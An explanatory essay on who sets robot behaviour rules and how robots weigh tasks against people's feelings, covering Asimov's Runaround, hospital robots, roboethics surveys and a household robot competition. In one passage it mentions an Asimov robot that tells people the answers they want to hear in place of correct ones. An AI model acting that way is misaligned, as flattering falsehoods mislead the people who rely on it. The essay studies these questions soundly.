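# Robot behaviour rules: who sets them, and how a robot should weigh its task against people's feelings and opinions

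## What a robot behaviour rule is and who can set it

A robot behaviour rule sets what a robot does in a type of situation. Robots that work among people need such rules for when their job gets in people's way. Engineers have written them as limits on speed and distance, formulas that trade time against comfort, and lists of principles in plain English. The most famous examples, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, come from a 1942 short story and deal with life and death, but most real conflicts are smaller and happen many times a day.

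A hospital delivery robot is taking a blood sample to the laboratory when it comes up behind a patient recovering from an operation, who is walking slowly down the middle of the corridor with a drip stand. The robot can stay behind, squeeze past, stop, or announce itself until the patient moves over. Squeezing past might save a minute, but it might also annoy or frighten the patient. Someone has to decide what the robot does, and it is not obvious who that should be or how the robot should weigh the time saved against the patient's annoyance.

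The problem predates today's robots. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) studied a hospital that used Aethon's TUG, a box-shaped autonomous robot that delivered drugs. According to *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a reposted New Scientist article about the research, staff on the post-natal ward loved the robot, and one called it "my buddy". On the oncology ward, which was busier and more stressful, people found it extremely annoying, and some kicked it. One employee complained of standing aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on". The TUG had the same settings on both wards, so a rule that assumed one fixed level of annoyance would have been wrong on at least one of them.

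Some of the burden robots place on people never shows up as annoyance. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of people and robots in transit spaces, notes that people in public places do "accommodation work" for robots by clearing a path and adjusting their movement. Many of them are bystanders, whom the robot affects although they neither own it nor give it orders. When the patient with the drip stand shuffles aside, the robot's delivery time improves because the patient has done part of the navigating.

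### Five forms of rule

A rule can take several forms in a robot, and each form requires someone to supply something different. Below, *a* is an action the robot can take, T(*a*) is task performance (how well and how fast the robot does its job if it takes that action), and C(*a*) is the comfort of the people around it, which is negative if they are uncomfortable.

A priority order ranks the robot's aims, and a lower aim counts only when the higher ones are satisfied:

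A₁ = the actions that satisfy aim 1; A₂ = the actions in A₁ that also satisfy aim 2; and so on.

Someone has to rank the aims and set a pass mark for each, because without one there is no way to tell whether an aim is satisfied. Suppose the hospital puts "touch nobody" first, then "deliver within ten minutes", then "annoy nobody". The robot will pass people politely when it has time, but when it is running late it will pass them rudely to meet the ten-minute limit, however much that annoys them.

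With a hard limit, the robot may not cross a certain bound, whatever the gain to the task:

choose the *a* with the highest T(*a*), provided that d(*a*) ≥ d_min.

Here d(*a*) might be the robot's distance from the nearest person and d_min one metre. The designer must supply the quantity, the bound and a sensor good enough to measure it. The designer must also specify what the robot does when no way forward respects the bound, which is easy to forget. People may dislike a robot that stops in a narrow corridor, even though stopping is the obvious choice. *Look Further* (2026), a pilot study of robot navigation in residential buildings, had ten participants meet a robot in a corridor while a human operator secretly controlled it. They generally gave their lowest ratings to the version that simply stopped at a set distance. Such a small study cannot settle much, least of all for a hospital, but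 it suggests that designers should not assume stopping is harmless.

A weighted sum adds task performance and comfort, each multiplied by a chosen weight, and the robot takes the action with the highest total:

U(*a*) = w_T · T(*a*) + w_C · C(*a*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that overtaking saves 40 seconds and causes the patient 4 points of annoyance on a ten-point scale, while staying behind does neither. The robot then overtakes if a point of annoyance counts for less than ten seconds, and somebody has to choose that weighting. The hospital gains the time, while the patient bears the annoyance. A robot can also be too polite. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) describes earlier corridor experiments in which a robot that passed too close invaded people's space and one that swung too wide looked inefficient.

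Engineers who would rather not name an exchange rate can try to extract one from people's choices. The result is a learned preference:

find a score r such that r(*a*) > r(*b*), as far as possible, wherever people preferred *a* to *b*; then choose the *a* with the highest r(*a*).

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train a system on people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, engineers train a model to reproduce those comparisons as scores, and the system learns to act in ways that score well. Somebody still decides whom to ask and which situations to show them, and the choice of people matters because an oncology nurse and a post-natal nurse would have taught the TUG different things.

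The last form is a written instruction, which a foundation model (a large model that engineers train on broad data, here used to direct a robot) applies to the scene in front of it:

*a* = M(rules, scene, order).

Robot behaviour rules can be written as ordinary sentences for a model, M, to follow. Sermanet and colleagues recall that in 2009 roboticists said nobody could program Asimov's laws because "they are in English". By 2025, Sermanet's team at Google DeepMind was putting rules written in English into the prompt of the model that controls the robot. This approach requires a model that interprets the rules as their author meant them.

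These forms can be combined. A written instruction can state a hard limit, and a learned score can be used in place of C(*a*). A rule can also be written in one form and implemented in the robot in another, and Asimov based the plot of his story on that difference.

### Speedy's circle

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, states the Three Laws in order of priority. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, except where that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

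Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the cells that shield their station from the sun. Donovan sends the robot Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and the robot's positions, which Donovan has plotted, form a rough circle around the pool.

Powell works out why. The laws act inside the robot as competing "potentials", or weights. The manufacturer had strengthened the law of self-protection in this model because it was so expensive, and Donovan had given his order casually, so the pull to obey was weak. That pull is the same at every distance from the pool, but gas there threatens the robot's iron body, and the danger grows as Speedy gets nearer. Speedy advances when it is far enough away for the order to outweigh the danger, retreats when it gets too close, and so ends up circling the pool at the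 distance where the two are equal.

If the laws had worked as written, Speedy would have fetched the selenium whatever the damage to itself, because even a casual order outranks self-protection. Instead, it weighed the order against the danger and settled on a compromise that exposed it to some of the danger and got no selenium. Weighing can fail this way when it gives a robot credit for getting closer to a goal, even if getting partway there achieves nothing. A hospital robot could make the same mistake by hovering behind the patient, close enough to be unpleasant but too slow to be useful to the laboratory.

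Donovan first tries to increase the danger. The men have their robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, and the acid gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. Speedy backs away, but returns to its circle once the gas drifts off. Powell realizes too late that changing the weight of either the order or the danger only moves the point where the two balance.

Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the episode as an example of "Buridan's ass", the donkey that starves midway between two equal piles of hay. He proposes that a robot should recognise such a deadlock and then either choose an option at random or move a little way in any direction and reconsider. The small move would help the donkey, since one pile would then be nearer, but it wouldn't help Speedy. A step inward raises the danger and a step outward lowers it, so either step leads back to the circle. Speedy would need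 to make an arbitrary choice, Clarke's other option, and then carry it through.

Powell solves the problem by invoking the First Law, which overrides the others however strongly they are weighted. He walks into sunlight that his suit can withstand for about twenty minutes and calls for help, and Speedy stops circling and carries Powell to the shade. The men then send the robot to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

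The maker and the user had each set one of the weights without considering the other. Donovan had also left the most important fact out of his order, which was that two lives would soon depend on the selenium. A delivery robot has the same problem if its rule ignores what it is carrying, because the rule then lets it push past people as much for a bag of sweets as for a blood sample.

### Feelings, opinions and interests

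The symbol C(*a*) stood for "comfort", which combines a person's feelings, opinions and interests, even though these can differ. Feelings are what the person experiences, such as fright, annoyance or pleasure. Opinions are what the person thinks the robot should do. Interests are what is good for the person, whether or not the person feels it or agrees.

Another hospital robot, Moxi, has affected nurses' feelings, opinions and interests. Made by Diligent Robotics, it is five feet tall, weighs about 300 pounds and carries supplies, medicines and laboratory samples. MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington state, introduced it in 2023 and had 14 of them at the peak. Proof News' June 2026 report, *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, describes how one Moxi followed a nurse into a lift and wedged her into a corner, so that she had to ride up to the robot's floor before she could get out. Her annoyance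 is a feeling, and better steering would have prevented it. Ruth Gelbach, a nurse at another of the group's hospitals, objected to the robot being introduced at all. Nurses had been asking for extra staff so that they could take breaks, and she took the robot's arrival as a sign that management thought robots were worth the money and nurses were not. That is an opinion about whether the robot should have been there, and better steering would not have addressed it. The breaks are an interest, because nurses need them whether or not they like Moxi.

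This evidence favours one side. The nurses spoke during or after a dispute over working conditions, and their union has campaigned on the subject. Diligent Robotics reports more than 1.3 million completed tasks across its customers and says that the early deployments helped it to improve the robot. The figures for time saved are also uncertain. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026) cites a pilot study in which Moxi delivered medicines four times faster than before, but the earlier speed was an anecdotal estimate from staff. Anyone filling in a weighted sum for Moxi would have to guess both the benefit of its work and its effect on the nurses.

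The patient in the corridor may feel no annoyance and may even think that a robot carrying a blood sample should go first. But the patient may also be so unsteady that a robot passing close by could cause a fall. Annoyance ratings and opinion polls would miss that danger. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, which draws on 53 hours of observation at a large medical centre in New England, lists patients' differing physical and cognitive abilities among the barriers to using robots there.

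A robot that attends to people's feelings can also work against their interests. Clarke points to an Asimov story about a mind-reading robot that counts hurt feelings as injury. Because the robot must not injure anyone, it gives people the answers they want to hear instead of the correct ones.

### Who sets the rule, and with what right

The rule-setter is the person or body whose judgment the rule reflects. Moxi's maker programmed how the robot moves and responds. The hospital group, as its owner, decided where to put it and when to withdraw it. The nurses, as users, decided what to load into it, and one told Proof News that candy was the item they sent to other floors most often. Rules for other robots come from an expert such as a medical ethicist, from members of the public who answered a survey, or from the state.

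These roles overlap. If a hospital instructs its robots never to harm a patient, the maker still decides whether frightening a patient counts as harm. Clarke quotes a character in one of Asimov's later novels who worries that the laws may be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". Users pose a different problem, because a robot that obeys whoever is speaking will obey children, criminals and well-meaning people who do not know what they are asking for.

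Legitimacy is a rule-setter's right to bind the people its rule affects. Four tests help assess it, and a rule-setter can pass some and fail others.

One question is whether anyone consulted the people affected. The complaint about Moxi was largely about this. Nodell (2026) writes in *Saying goodbye to Moxi, the AI-powered robot*, a Washington State Nurses Association article, that nurses needed "a voice at the table". The association's director, David Keepnews, had said in the Tacoma News Tribune's *Tacoma General’s newest employee works 22 hours a day and says little* that the association did not oppose the robot in principle but was concerned about new technology arriving without nurses' involvement. Neither Nodell nor Proof News reports that anyone asked the patients.

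Whoever sets a rule should also know the facts it depends on, and one person rarely knows them all. In a hospital, for example, an engineer knows how quickly a 300-pound robot can stop, while a nurse knows which patients are likely to fall and how long a blood sample can wait.

If the robot knocks the patient over, an identifiable person or organisation should have to explain the rule and bear the consequences. Responsibility is easiest to assign when one body wrote the rule and ran the robot. It is harder to assign when the rule is a learned preference, because the judgment came from many people who each compared a few pairs of actions without seeing the corridor.

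The remaining test is whether people can contest the rule and get it changed. Clarke expected most of a machine's values to be implicit and scattered across the system, so that nobody could take one out and replace it. Sermanet and colleagues recommend written rules partly because people can read and modify them, but they decline to propose one universal set, since laws and cultures differ. A robot's maker can also make changes. *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that Aethon used the hospital findings to improve the TUG. At MultiCare, nurses stopped using Moxi, and in August 2025 the management of Tacoma General withdrew it, citing low use. The patient with the drip stand does not have that option, and has to find a nurse or a manager willing to take up the complaint.

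## The robot and the lift: rules taken from a survey

The patient in the corridor has little chance of changing a robot's rule once the robot has arrived, but a designer could ask people in the patient's position beforehand what the rule should be. Between 2012 and 2014, a small group of roboticists from the Open Roboethics initiative tried this with a mail robot and a lift. AJung Moon, then a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, had helped to found the initiative, which was a think tank.

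Moon and four colleagues presented the idea in April 2012 at We Robot, a conference on robots and the law at the University of Miami. The conference's video archive lists their talk as work in progress. *Web sites* (2013), a notice in the journal *Industrial Robot*, describes the initiative as a new wiki based on Moon's vision for the field. The team had a pilot to report by the next conference, at Stanford in April 2013. Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) lists their paper under the panel "Designing Values".

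In the pilot, a robot with a package for someone upstairs reaches the lift and finds a person there. The Open Roboethics initiative's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* explains that, for safety reasons, the robot cannot ride with anyone, so one of them has to wait. The team varied whether the package was urgent, whether the person was waiting outside or already in the lift, and whether the person had empty hands, carried something heavy or used a wheelchair. This gave 12 situations.

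Moon describes the survey in Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014). Eight people went through the twelve situations online and ranked four actions in each by how appropriate they were:

- yield, by saying "Go ahead. I will ride the next one";
- do nothing, and remain standing by the lift;
- insist, by saying that it has urgent mail, asking the person to get out, and then taking the lift;
- open a dialogue, by telling the person about its urgent mission and asking whether they are in a hurry.

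When the mail was urgent, dialogue ranked highest and doing nothing ranked lowest. When it was not urgent, yielding ranked highest and insisting ranked lowest. Both results held whoever the person was, including someone in a wheelchair, so the twelve situations produced only two rules. Moon concluded that ethical behaviour "is highly dependent on the context", but in these results only the urgency of the mail changed what ranked highest or lowest.

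Oddly, when the mail was urgent, the respondents as a group ranked doing nothing last, below even telling a wheelchair user to get out of the lift. Moon's article suggests that a wheelchair user might not feel obliged to leave. Perhaps the respondents thought that a silent robot helped nobody, since the mail would be late and the person would not know what the robot needed.

The wording may also have affected the answers. In both the insisting and dialogue options, the robot says its errand is urgent, which is false in half the situations. If respondents saw the same wording throughout, some of those who ranked insisting last for ordinary mail may have objected to the lie.

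### From rankings to rewards

The team then put the results into a PR2, a research robot made by Willow Garage. They used the rankings to identify the most and least appropriate actions in each situation. A learning program repeatedly tried actions in each situation. It received its largest reward for the most appropriate action and its largest penalty for the least appropriate one, until it consistently chose the most appropriate action.

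A simple program of this kind keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of how good action *a* is in situation *s*, and corrects it after every try:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α · [r(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *a*)].

Here r is the reward the team took from the survey, and α is a fraction that sets how far each try moves the estimate. With a starting estimate of 0, a reward of 1 and an α of one half, the estimate goes to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and so on towards 1. In the end the estimates match the rewards, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate.

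That action had already ranked first in the survey. An engineer could have typed twelve answers into a table and got the same behaviour. Learning would have added something if the robot had faced situations that nobody had ranked, but the survey covered every situation in the pilot. Moon told the technology site Motherboard that the experiment was "a lot dumber than you might imagine it to be", because the team had simplified it to focus on the decision-making algorithm.

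The robot also had to identify which situation it was in. According to Moon's article, the PR2 detects the scenario that fits best, but Motherboard reports that it could not recognise the circumstances without data the team had programmed in beforehand. In a real building, the robot would have to notice the wheelchair and judge whether a box was heavy.

The robot would also have to know whether the mail was urgent, which matters most because it determines which of the two rules applies. The robot can't detect urgency with a camera, so it has to rely on the sender, who gains from marking everything "urgent" and never meets the person at the lift.

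A more recent design is meant to check such claims. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026), a robot in a public space has to choose between Alice, whose child needs a bathroom, and Bob, who is elderly. Both are registered customers with profiles they supplied through an app. The robot requires outside proof of some kinds of emergency, such as a boarding pass from someone who claims to be late for a flight, and infers others from its sensors. Customers may withhold details, but doing so can lower their priority because the robot decides without those details. The design also depends on registered profiles, which a stranger waiting for a lift would not have.

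### What the dialogue leaves open

If the robot asks whether the person is in a hurry, someone still has to decide what it does with the answer. According to Motherboard, if the person said yes, the PR2 extended its arm and let them pass. None of the four options in the survey included that step, so it seems to have come from the researchers. In effect, they let the person at the lift decide, so urgent mail would wait for anyone who claimed to be in a hurry.

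This may still be a good rule. It takes a few seconds and accounts for whether this person is in a hurry today, which no survey could show. But it favours people who are willing to exaggerate, and it does little for someone who cannot hear the robot or does not speak its language.

Moon took the popularity of dialogue as a sign that designers should build robots that communicate and negotiate, and rely less on principles that fix the robot's action in advance. But respondents may have liked dialogue because it let them avoid choosing between the mail and the person. One way to separate these explanations would have been to ask what the robot should do if the mail is urgent and the person is also in a hurry.

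### Whom to ask

People disagree about what a robot should do, which is one reason to survey them. Moon argues that the answer depends on whom you ask and on the beliefs that have shaped their values. If so, engineers who rely on their own judgment impose one set of values on everyone else. The initiative aimed to give users, industry, policymakers and academics a say, and it told visitors to its website that their answers would directly affect how a robot behaves.

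A survey about particular situations also gives answers that an engineer can program. Anyone can read a table of twelve situations and object to one row, which would be much harder with a weight in a formula. A survey can also reach bystanders as well as customers.

A survey of eight people is too small to provide that kind of legitimacy. If the public were evenly divided between two actions, there would still be a 73 per cent chance that at least five of eight randomly chosen people would favour the same one. Moon called the survey a pilot, and a pilot can show that a method works without showing what the public wants. Her article does not mention whether any of the eight used a wheelchair, although a third of the situations involved one. The initiative's later poll on a care robot had more than 320 respondents, according to Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?*.

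Surveying more people would not necessarily produce agreement. Dieter Vanderelst, a researcher at Bristol who ran his own survey on robot behaviour, pointed out that wide disagreement would make ethical behaviour a matter of opinion, and that users might then have to tune their robots before using them. *COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that works somewhat like this. When another person gets in its way or gives it an order, a language model uses the user's earlier choices to predict what the user would prefer. This suits a conflict in the user's own kitchen, but at a public lift it would leave the decision to the robot's user, who wants the mail delivered.

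Respondents may also lack the knowledge needed to make a good rule. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot sorting pills with an older adult and a robot playing a game with a child. Asking both groups lets a designer see where they differ, but someone must then decide which group's answer to follow.

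The number of questions also multiplies with each factor added. If the mail robot's designers want to account for whether the person is in a hurry, whether there are stairs nearby, and whether one, two or several people are waiting, the twelve situations become 12 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144, and each respondent has to rank four actions in all of them. "We can't survey everyone endlessly," Moon told Motherboard. She suggested collecting data from sensors in people's homes instead. But sensors record what people do, and people who step aside for a robot may still think it should have waited.

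### How the counting decides the outcome

Even with a large and well-chosen group, someone has to combine the rankings to produce a rule. Moon's article does not give the formula the team used, and the choice of formula can affect the resulting rule.

In an invented group of eight, five people rank the actions in the order yield, dialogue, nothing, insist, and the other three rank them dialogue, nothing, insist, yield. One way to combine the rankings is to count first choices. Another is to give each action 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and 0 for a last.

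| Action | First choices | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 5 | 5 × 3 + 3 × 0 = 15 |
| Dialogue | 3 | 5 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 19 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11 |
| Insist | 0 | 5 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3 |

Yielding wins 5 to 3 if first choices are counted, but dialogue wins 19 to 15 on points. The learning program would reward whichever action won, so the counting method would change the robot's behaviour even though the respondents' answers stayed the same.

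Both methods have some merit. Five of the eight prefer yielding to every other action, and overruling such a clear majority seems strange. But all eight put dialogue first or second, while three put yielding last. A rule that applies to everyone should perhaps avoid the action some of them like least. However, a ranking does not show how strongly anyone objects to an action. The three may think yielding is terrible or only slightly worse than insisting, and it gets the same points either way.

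The points also depend on which actions are on the list. Nobody in the example ranks doing nothing or insisting first. If the designers remove both, leaving one point for first place and none for second, yielding wins by 5 to 3. Those two actions had helped dialogue because the three dissenters could rank them between dialogue and yielding, which widened the gap in points. Whoever writes the list therefore has some control over the result, and in the pilot the researchers wrote it.

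Both methods give every respondent's ranking equal weight, as votes usually do, even though the rule burdens some respondents far more than others. If one of the eight uses a wheelchair and cannot take the stairs, her ranking counts as much as that of a colleague who could walk up one floor.

### The person behind the robot

A robot at a lift usually has someone waiting for it, and survey answers may depend on whether respondents think of that person. In *The Human Behind the Robot*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024) gave 86 people illustrated descriptions of eleven conflicts with robots and self-driving vehicles. Participants used a slider from 0 to 100 per cent to rate how likely they were to give the machine priority in each conflict. The averages ranged from 29 per cent for an empty self-driving car heading for the same parking space to 83 per cent for a robot already ahead of them in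 a food queue.

The survey presented two of the conflicts twice. In one, a telepresence robot, through which a distant person can see and speak, asked for priority at a lift. Participants judged this conflict first with no user connected and later with a user connected, and the stated likelihood of giving way rose by 14 percentage points. In the other, which was over a parking space, the likelihood rose by 20 points when the car trying to park was full of passengers.

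Babel and colleagues interpret the difference as a bias, because an empty car may be on its way to collect just as many people. The experiment doesn't quite support that interpretation. Participants always saw the version without a visible person first, so they may have guessed from the repetition what the researchers were interested in. It may also be reasonable to give less priority to a telepresence robot that nobody is using.

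People may also act differently from how they say they would. The earlier research that the team cites is mixed. In one simulation, people stepped aside for robots on urgent tasks even when this hurt their own performance. Other studies found people less willing to help a robot, in one case even though its task was considered more urgent.

The participants' written reasons are more revealing. A man of 61 wrote about a delivery robot at a lift, "The robot can wait. I am a human." A woman of 22 wrote that the same robot was trying to bring a delivery to a human. Unlike the man, who was comparing a person with a machine, she was also thinking of the customer.

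The mail robot in Moon's survey could say its mail was urgent, but never said who needed the mail. Respondents might have ranked insisting higher if the robot had mentioned a patient waiting for medicine, and lower if it had mentioned the boss's lunch. A survey designer can shift the answers by including or omitting the recipient.

Babel and colleagues suggest that people who cannot tell whom a robot represents could give it the benefit of the doubt and treat it as a person's stand-in. They also suggest that medical delivery robots might have the same rights as emergency vehicles. But they see a problem with giving robots the same standing as their owners, because someone who can afford ten robots could hold ten places in a queue. People might also object less to waiting behind a robot that shops for a disabled owner than behind one that shops for a rich owner. A rule that took this into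 account would require the robot to tell strangers something about its owner.

### Newer surveys and simulated respondents

Researchers have continued to ask the public about robot dilemmas, with different ways of collecting the answers. Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, set up an unsupervised exhibit in Karlsruhe during a five-day public event. Four posters showed a humanoid robot with two options:

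- A child runs into the road. The robot can stop the child or inform the parents.
- An elderly woman is struggling to find change while a queue builds up behind her. The robot can help her or ask other customers to do so.
- Two children are fighting at school. The robot can separate them or call a teacher.
- Two patients urgently need scarce care during a pandemic. The robot can decide who goes first or wait for a doctor.

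Visitors were supposed to choose the blue or the orange option and write its consequences on a note of the same colour. They left 65 notes but did not use the colours consistently. The researchers could not reliably count the votes, so they sorted the comments by theme.

Many visitors wanted the robot to stop the child at once. They were more hesitant about the fight, and some proposed that the robot watch or give a verbal warning, neither of which was an option on the poster. In the hospital case, some wanted the robot to try to save both patients, and others rejected the idea that a robot should make such a choice. A strict two-way vote would have forced these people to choose an answer they did not agree with. Their comments would be harder to turn into rewards than Moon's rankings, but they could help a designer write a better list of options. The comments cannot show what people in Karlsruhe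 think in general, because Mital and colleagues collected no demographic data and could not ask anyone to explain an unclear note.

*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) draws on a much larger group to compare attitudes in Germany and Japan to an autonomous cleaning robot that people might come across by chance. Of 427 respondents, 345 passed both attention checks, 176 in Germany and 169 in Japan. Nearly a fifth failed at least one, and at that rate one or two of Moon's eight respondents would have failed as well. But the survey concerns whether people accept the robot's existence in public space, and someone who accepts it can still want it to wait for the next lift.

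California State University, Fullerton's *Human-in-the-Loop Ethical AI for Social Robots* comes closer to Moon's method, since its organisers collect people's judgments as training data for robots. Their scenarios include assisted suicide and choosing whom to rescue first, which a delivery robot will face far less often than a crowded lift.

Some researchers now generate the reactions instead of asking people. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents 8,707 household situations in which a robot has to choose between human values. In one, a woman is crying against the wall of a hallway with water on the floor, and the robot can mop up or try to comfort her. Language models wrote the situations around personal details, such as age, country and occupation, taken from a survey covering 64 countries. Language models also wrote what each affected person would think of each action, including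 whether that person would support or oppose it.

This gets round the limit that Moon described, since a computer can produce answers for thousands of situations, but nobody asked the householders. People checked the results (one author spent about 30 hours reviewing images), which can remove impossible scenes but cannot show that a real person in that hallway would agree with the invented one. Han and colleagues use the situations to test models, and invented reactions may be good enough for that. As a source of rules, they would lack the consent or objection of actual people, which is the main thing a survey offers.

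The choice of participants also matters when they are simulated. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 368 simulated personas took part in 1,000 group deliberations to draft rules for groups of AI agents. The personas found the rule they most wanted more often in their own group's policy than in another group's, and judged that their own group's policy represented them better. A different selection of personas would presumably have written different rules.

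The PR2 followed its table, but a robot does not necessarily follow a preference it has been given. Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models of the kind that engineers use to plan robots' actions. Without instructions about which value to put first, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the researchers instructed them to prioritise a value that conflicted with those tendencies, the models chose the wrong action 80 per cent of the time on average.

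## The care robot asked for alcohol: owner, patient or doctor

A care robot may have to decide whether to obey the person it looks after when that person orders something harmful. In February 2015, the Open Roboethics initiative, which had also run the survey about a mail robot at a lift, published a poll about two invented patients.

Emma is 68 and an alcoholic. She is too old and unwell to cook or fetch things for herself, so she has a care robot at home. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells the robot to bring her a drink. Jack is 42 and severely obese, and a stroke has left him unable to move his right side. His doctor has advised a healthy diet to lower the risk of another stroke, but he tells his robot to bring him junk food.

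The initiative wanted to know whether it matters who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015), which launched the poll, points out that the buyer might be the patient, a hospital that sends the robot home with the patient, or a worried relative. In an earlier poll on self-driving cars, people who wanted the car to put its passengers first cited ownership: "I bought the car. It should protect me."

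Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports on 325 responses. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if someone else did. Most of the change was in "always" and "never", while support for "sometimes" and "often" stayed about the same. Almost half of those who chose "always" for a patient's own robot chose "never" for somebody else's. These people based their answer on ownership, although Emma's health and her wish for a drink are the same whoever owns the robot.

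When the poll asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly. This result is compatible with the earlier answers, although Robohub contrasts the two. If half the respondents think ownership should matter and answer accordingly, they can easily account for the drop from over three quarters to under half.

The poll has other limits. "Someone else" could be a daughter, a hospital or an insurance company, and people might trust a daughter's reasons more than an insurer's. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the public. An engineer would also need to know which situations "sometimes" covers before programming a robot to follow it.

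Robohub sorted the hundreds of comments into three attitudes. Some respondents put personal autonomy first, and one wrote that people should be able to do whatever they want with their property. Others put the patient's health first. Robohub labels this attitude "societal benefits", although the comments it quotes are mostly about the patient's own good. The rest wanted a compromise. One suggested the robot refuse once or twice, with "caring rhetoric", and then obey. Another suggested that the patient and doctor program the robot together.

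If the robot always gives in eventually, Emma will soon learn to ask three times. An agreement with her doctor could last longer, and she could make it while sober. But someone would still have to decide whether she can cancel it on an evening when she badly wants a drink.

### One mother's rules for a household

In the poll's scenario, Emma's drinking affected nobody else. In a family home, one person's order to a robot can endanger someone else, and several people may claim the right to give orders. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* (2021) describes a contest to design a robot that fetches things in a simulated home. The household was a single mother who worked as a police officer, her teenage daughter, the daughter's college-aged boyfriend, a baby and a dog. The house contained alcohol, the mother's work papers and her handgun.

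*Roboethics as a Design Challenge*, the organisers' account, explains that they wanted to turn ethical questions into an engineering task for anyone with basic programming skills. Seven teams tried, but only one, a group of four graduate students at the University of Toronto, handed in a full submission. They called their design JEEVES.

The students started from three principles. The robot should prevent harm to users, itself and its surroundings, it should respect people's privacy, and it should act as an extension of the mother, doing only what she would accept. From these they derived five rules:

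- The owner of an item can have the robot deliver it to anyone in the house, and nobody else can.
- The robot refuses a delivery that would create a hazard.
- The robot does not deliver alcohol when the mother is out.
- Whoever receives an item must know how to handle it without damaging it.
- The robot refuses if someone whom the item could harm is near the person asking.

If the daughter asks the robot to give the baby chocolate while the dog is in the room, the robot refuses because chocolate could harm the dog. If the boyfriend asks for an alcoholic drink, the robot refuses unless the mother requests the delivery herself. The second answer is stricter than the principle behind it, because the mother might be happy for him to have a beer without having said so. To follow the principle, the robot would have to predict whether she would accept this and bring the beer if so, but in the students'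 example it waits for her order.

Eleven judges, including lawyers, ethicists and people from industry, assessed the design. According to Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021), they generally found it understandable and simple to implement, but doubted it would work in other households. The initiative also polled 172 people, mostly in the United States. About 43 per cent thought the design dealt effectively with the ethical problems, about 18 per cent did not, and the rest were undecided. About 60 per cent disliked its assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good. More respondents seemed to value privacy than physical safety, although the students had put safety first. Robohub suggests that people may not believe a home robot can hurt them.

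One poll participant asked what happens when two parents disagree. The judges imagined a mother who had bought the robot jointly with a long-term girlfriend. Ownership cannot settle a dispute between two people who own the robot equally, so the household would need another rule.

Timothy Lee, a judge with a background in mechatronics, asked, "What if the mother is intoxicated and makes the wrong call?" The alcohol rule restricts deliveries only when the mother is out. If Emma were the mother in this house, JEEVES would bring her drinks whenever she was at home, unless it classified the next drink as a hazard.

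The students had designed the robot to hand the gun to nobody but the mother. Tae Wan Kim, a professor of business ethics, pointed out that the daughter might need it to defend herself if an armed thief broke in. The rule treats refusing as the safe choice, which it might not be in an emergency. But an exception for emergencies would require the robot to tell a real break-in from a teenager's false claim of one. The ban is probably still the better rule, especially if the robot can call the police, although in Kim's example they could arrive too late.

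### The case for each of them

Someone has to be responsible for what a robot does, and the owner is usually easy to identify, which is a good reason to give the owner authority. A hospital that lends Emma a robot to help her recover can reasonably refuse to let it carry whisky, just as it could tell a visiting nurse not to. Emma can return the robot if she dislikes those terms.

But Emma cannot cook for herself, so sending the robot back might leave her without meals. Some patients may not have chosen to have a robot at all. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a literature review, includes the worry that relatives will force a robot on a patient who has the capacity to consent. Owning a robot gives someone the right to withhold it, but not the right to decide what another adult drinks. If ownership decided the matter, whether a patient got her drink would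 depend on whether she could afford her own robot.

Emma claims that this is her body and her home. Her doctor has only advised her to stop drinking. If she could walk to the cupboard, she would be free to ignore that advice, so a robot that refuses to bring her alcohol turns the advice into a ban because she is disabled. The review quotes a 2012 warning by Sharkey and Sharkey that restraining people to prevent harm could lead to "authoritarian robotics". People in elder care seem to share some of this concern. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), all the groups the researchers consulted, including residents and caregivers, agreed that a resident's autonomy should come before care.

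Caregivers in that study made an exception for safety. For example, they did not want some residents to walk back to their rooms alone, because staff might be unable to find them afterwards. Addiction also makes it harder to know what respecting Emma's autonomy requires. If she told her doctor this morning that she wanted help to stop, a robot that obeys her tonight goes against her earlier request. This is a strong reply if she did ask for help, but the poll mentions only the doctor's advice.

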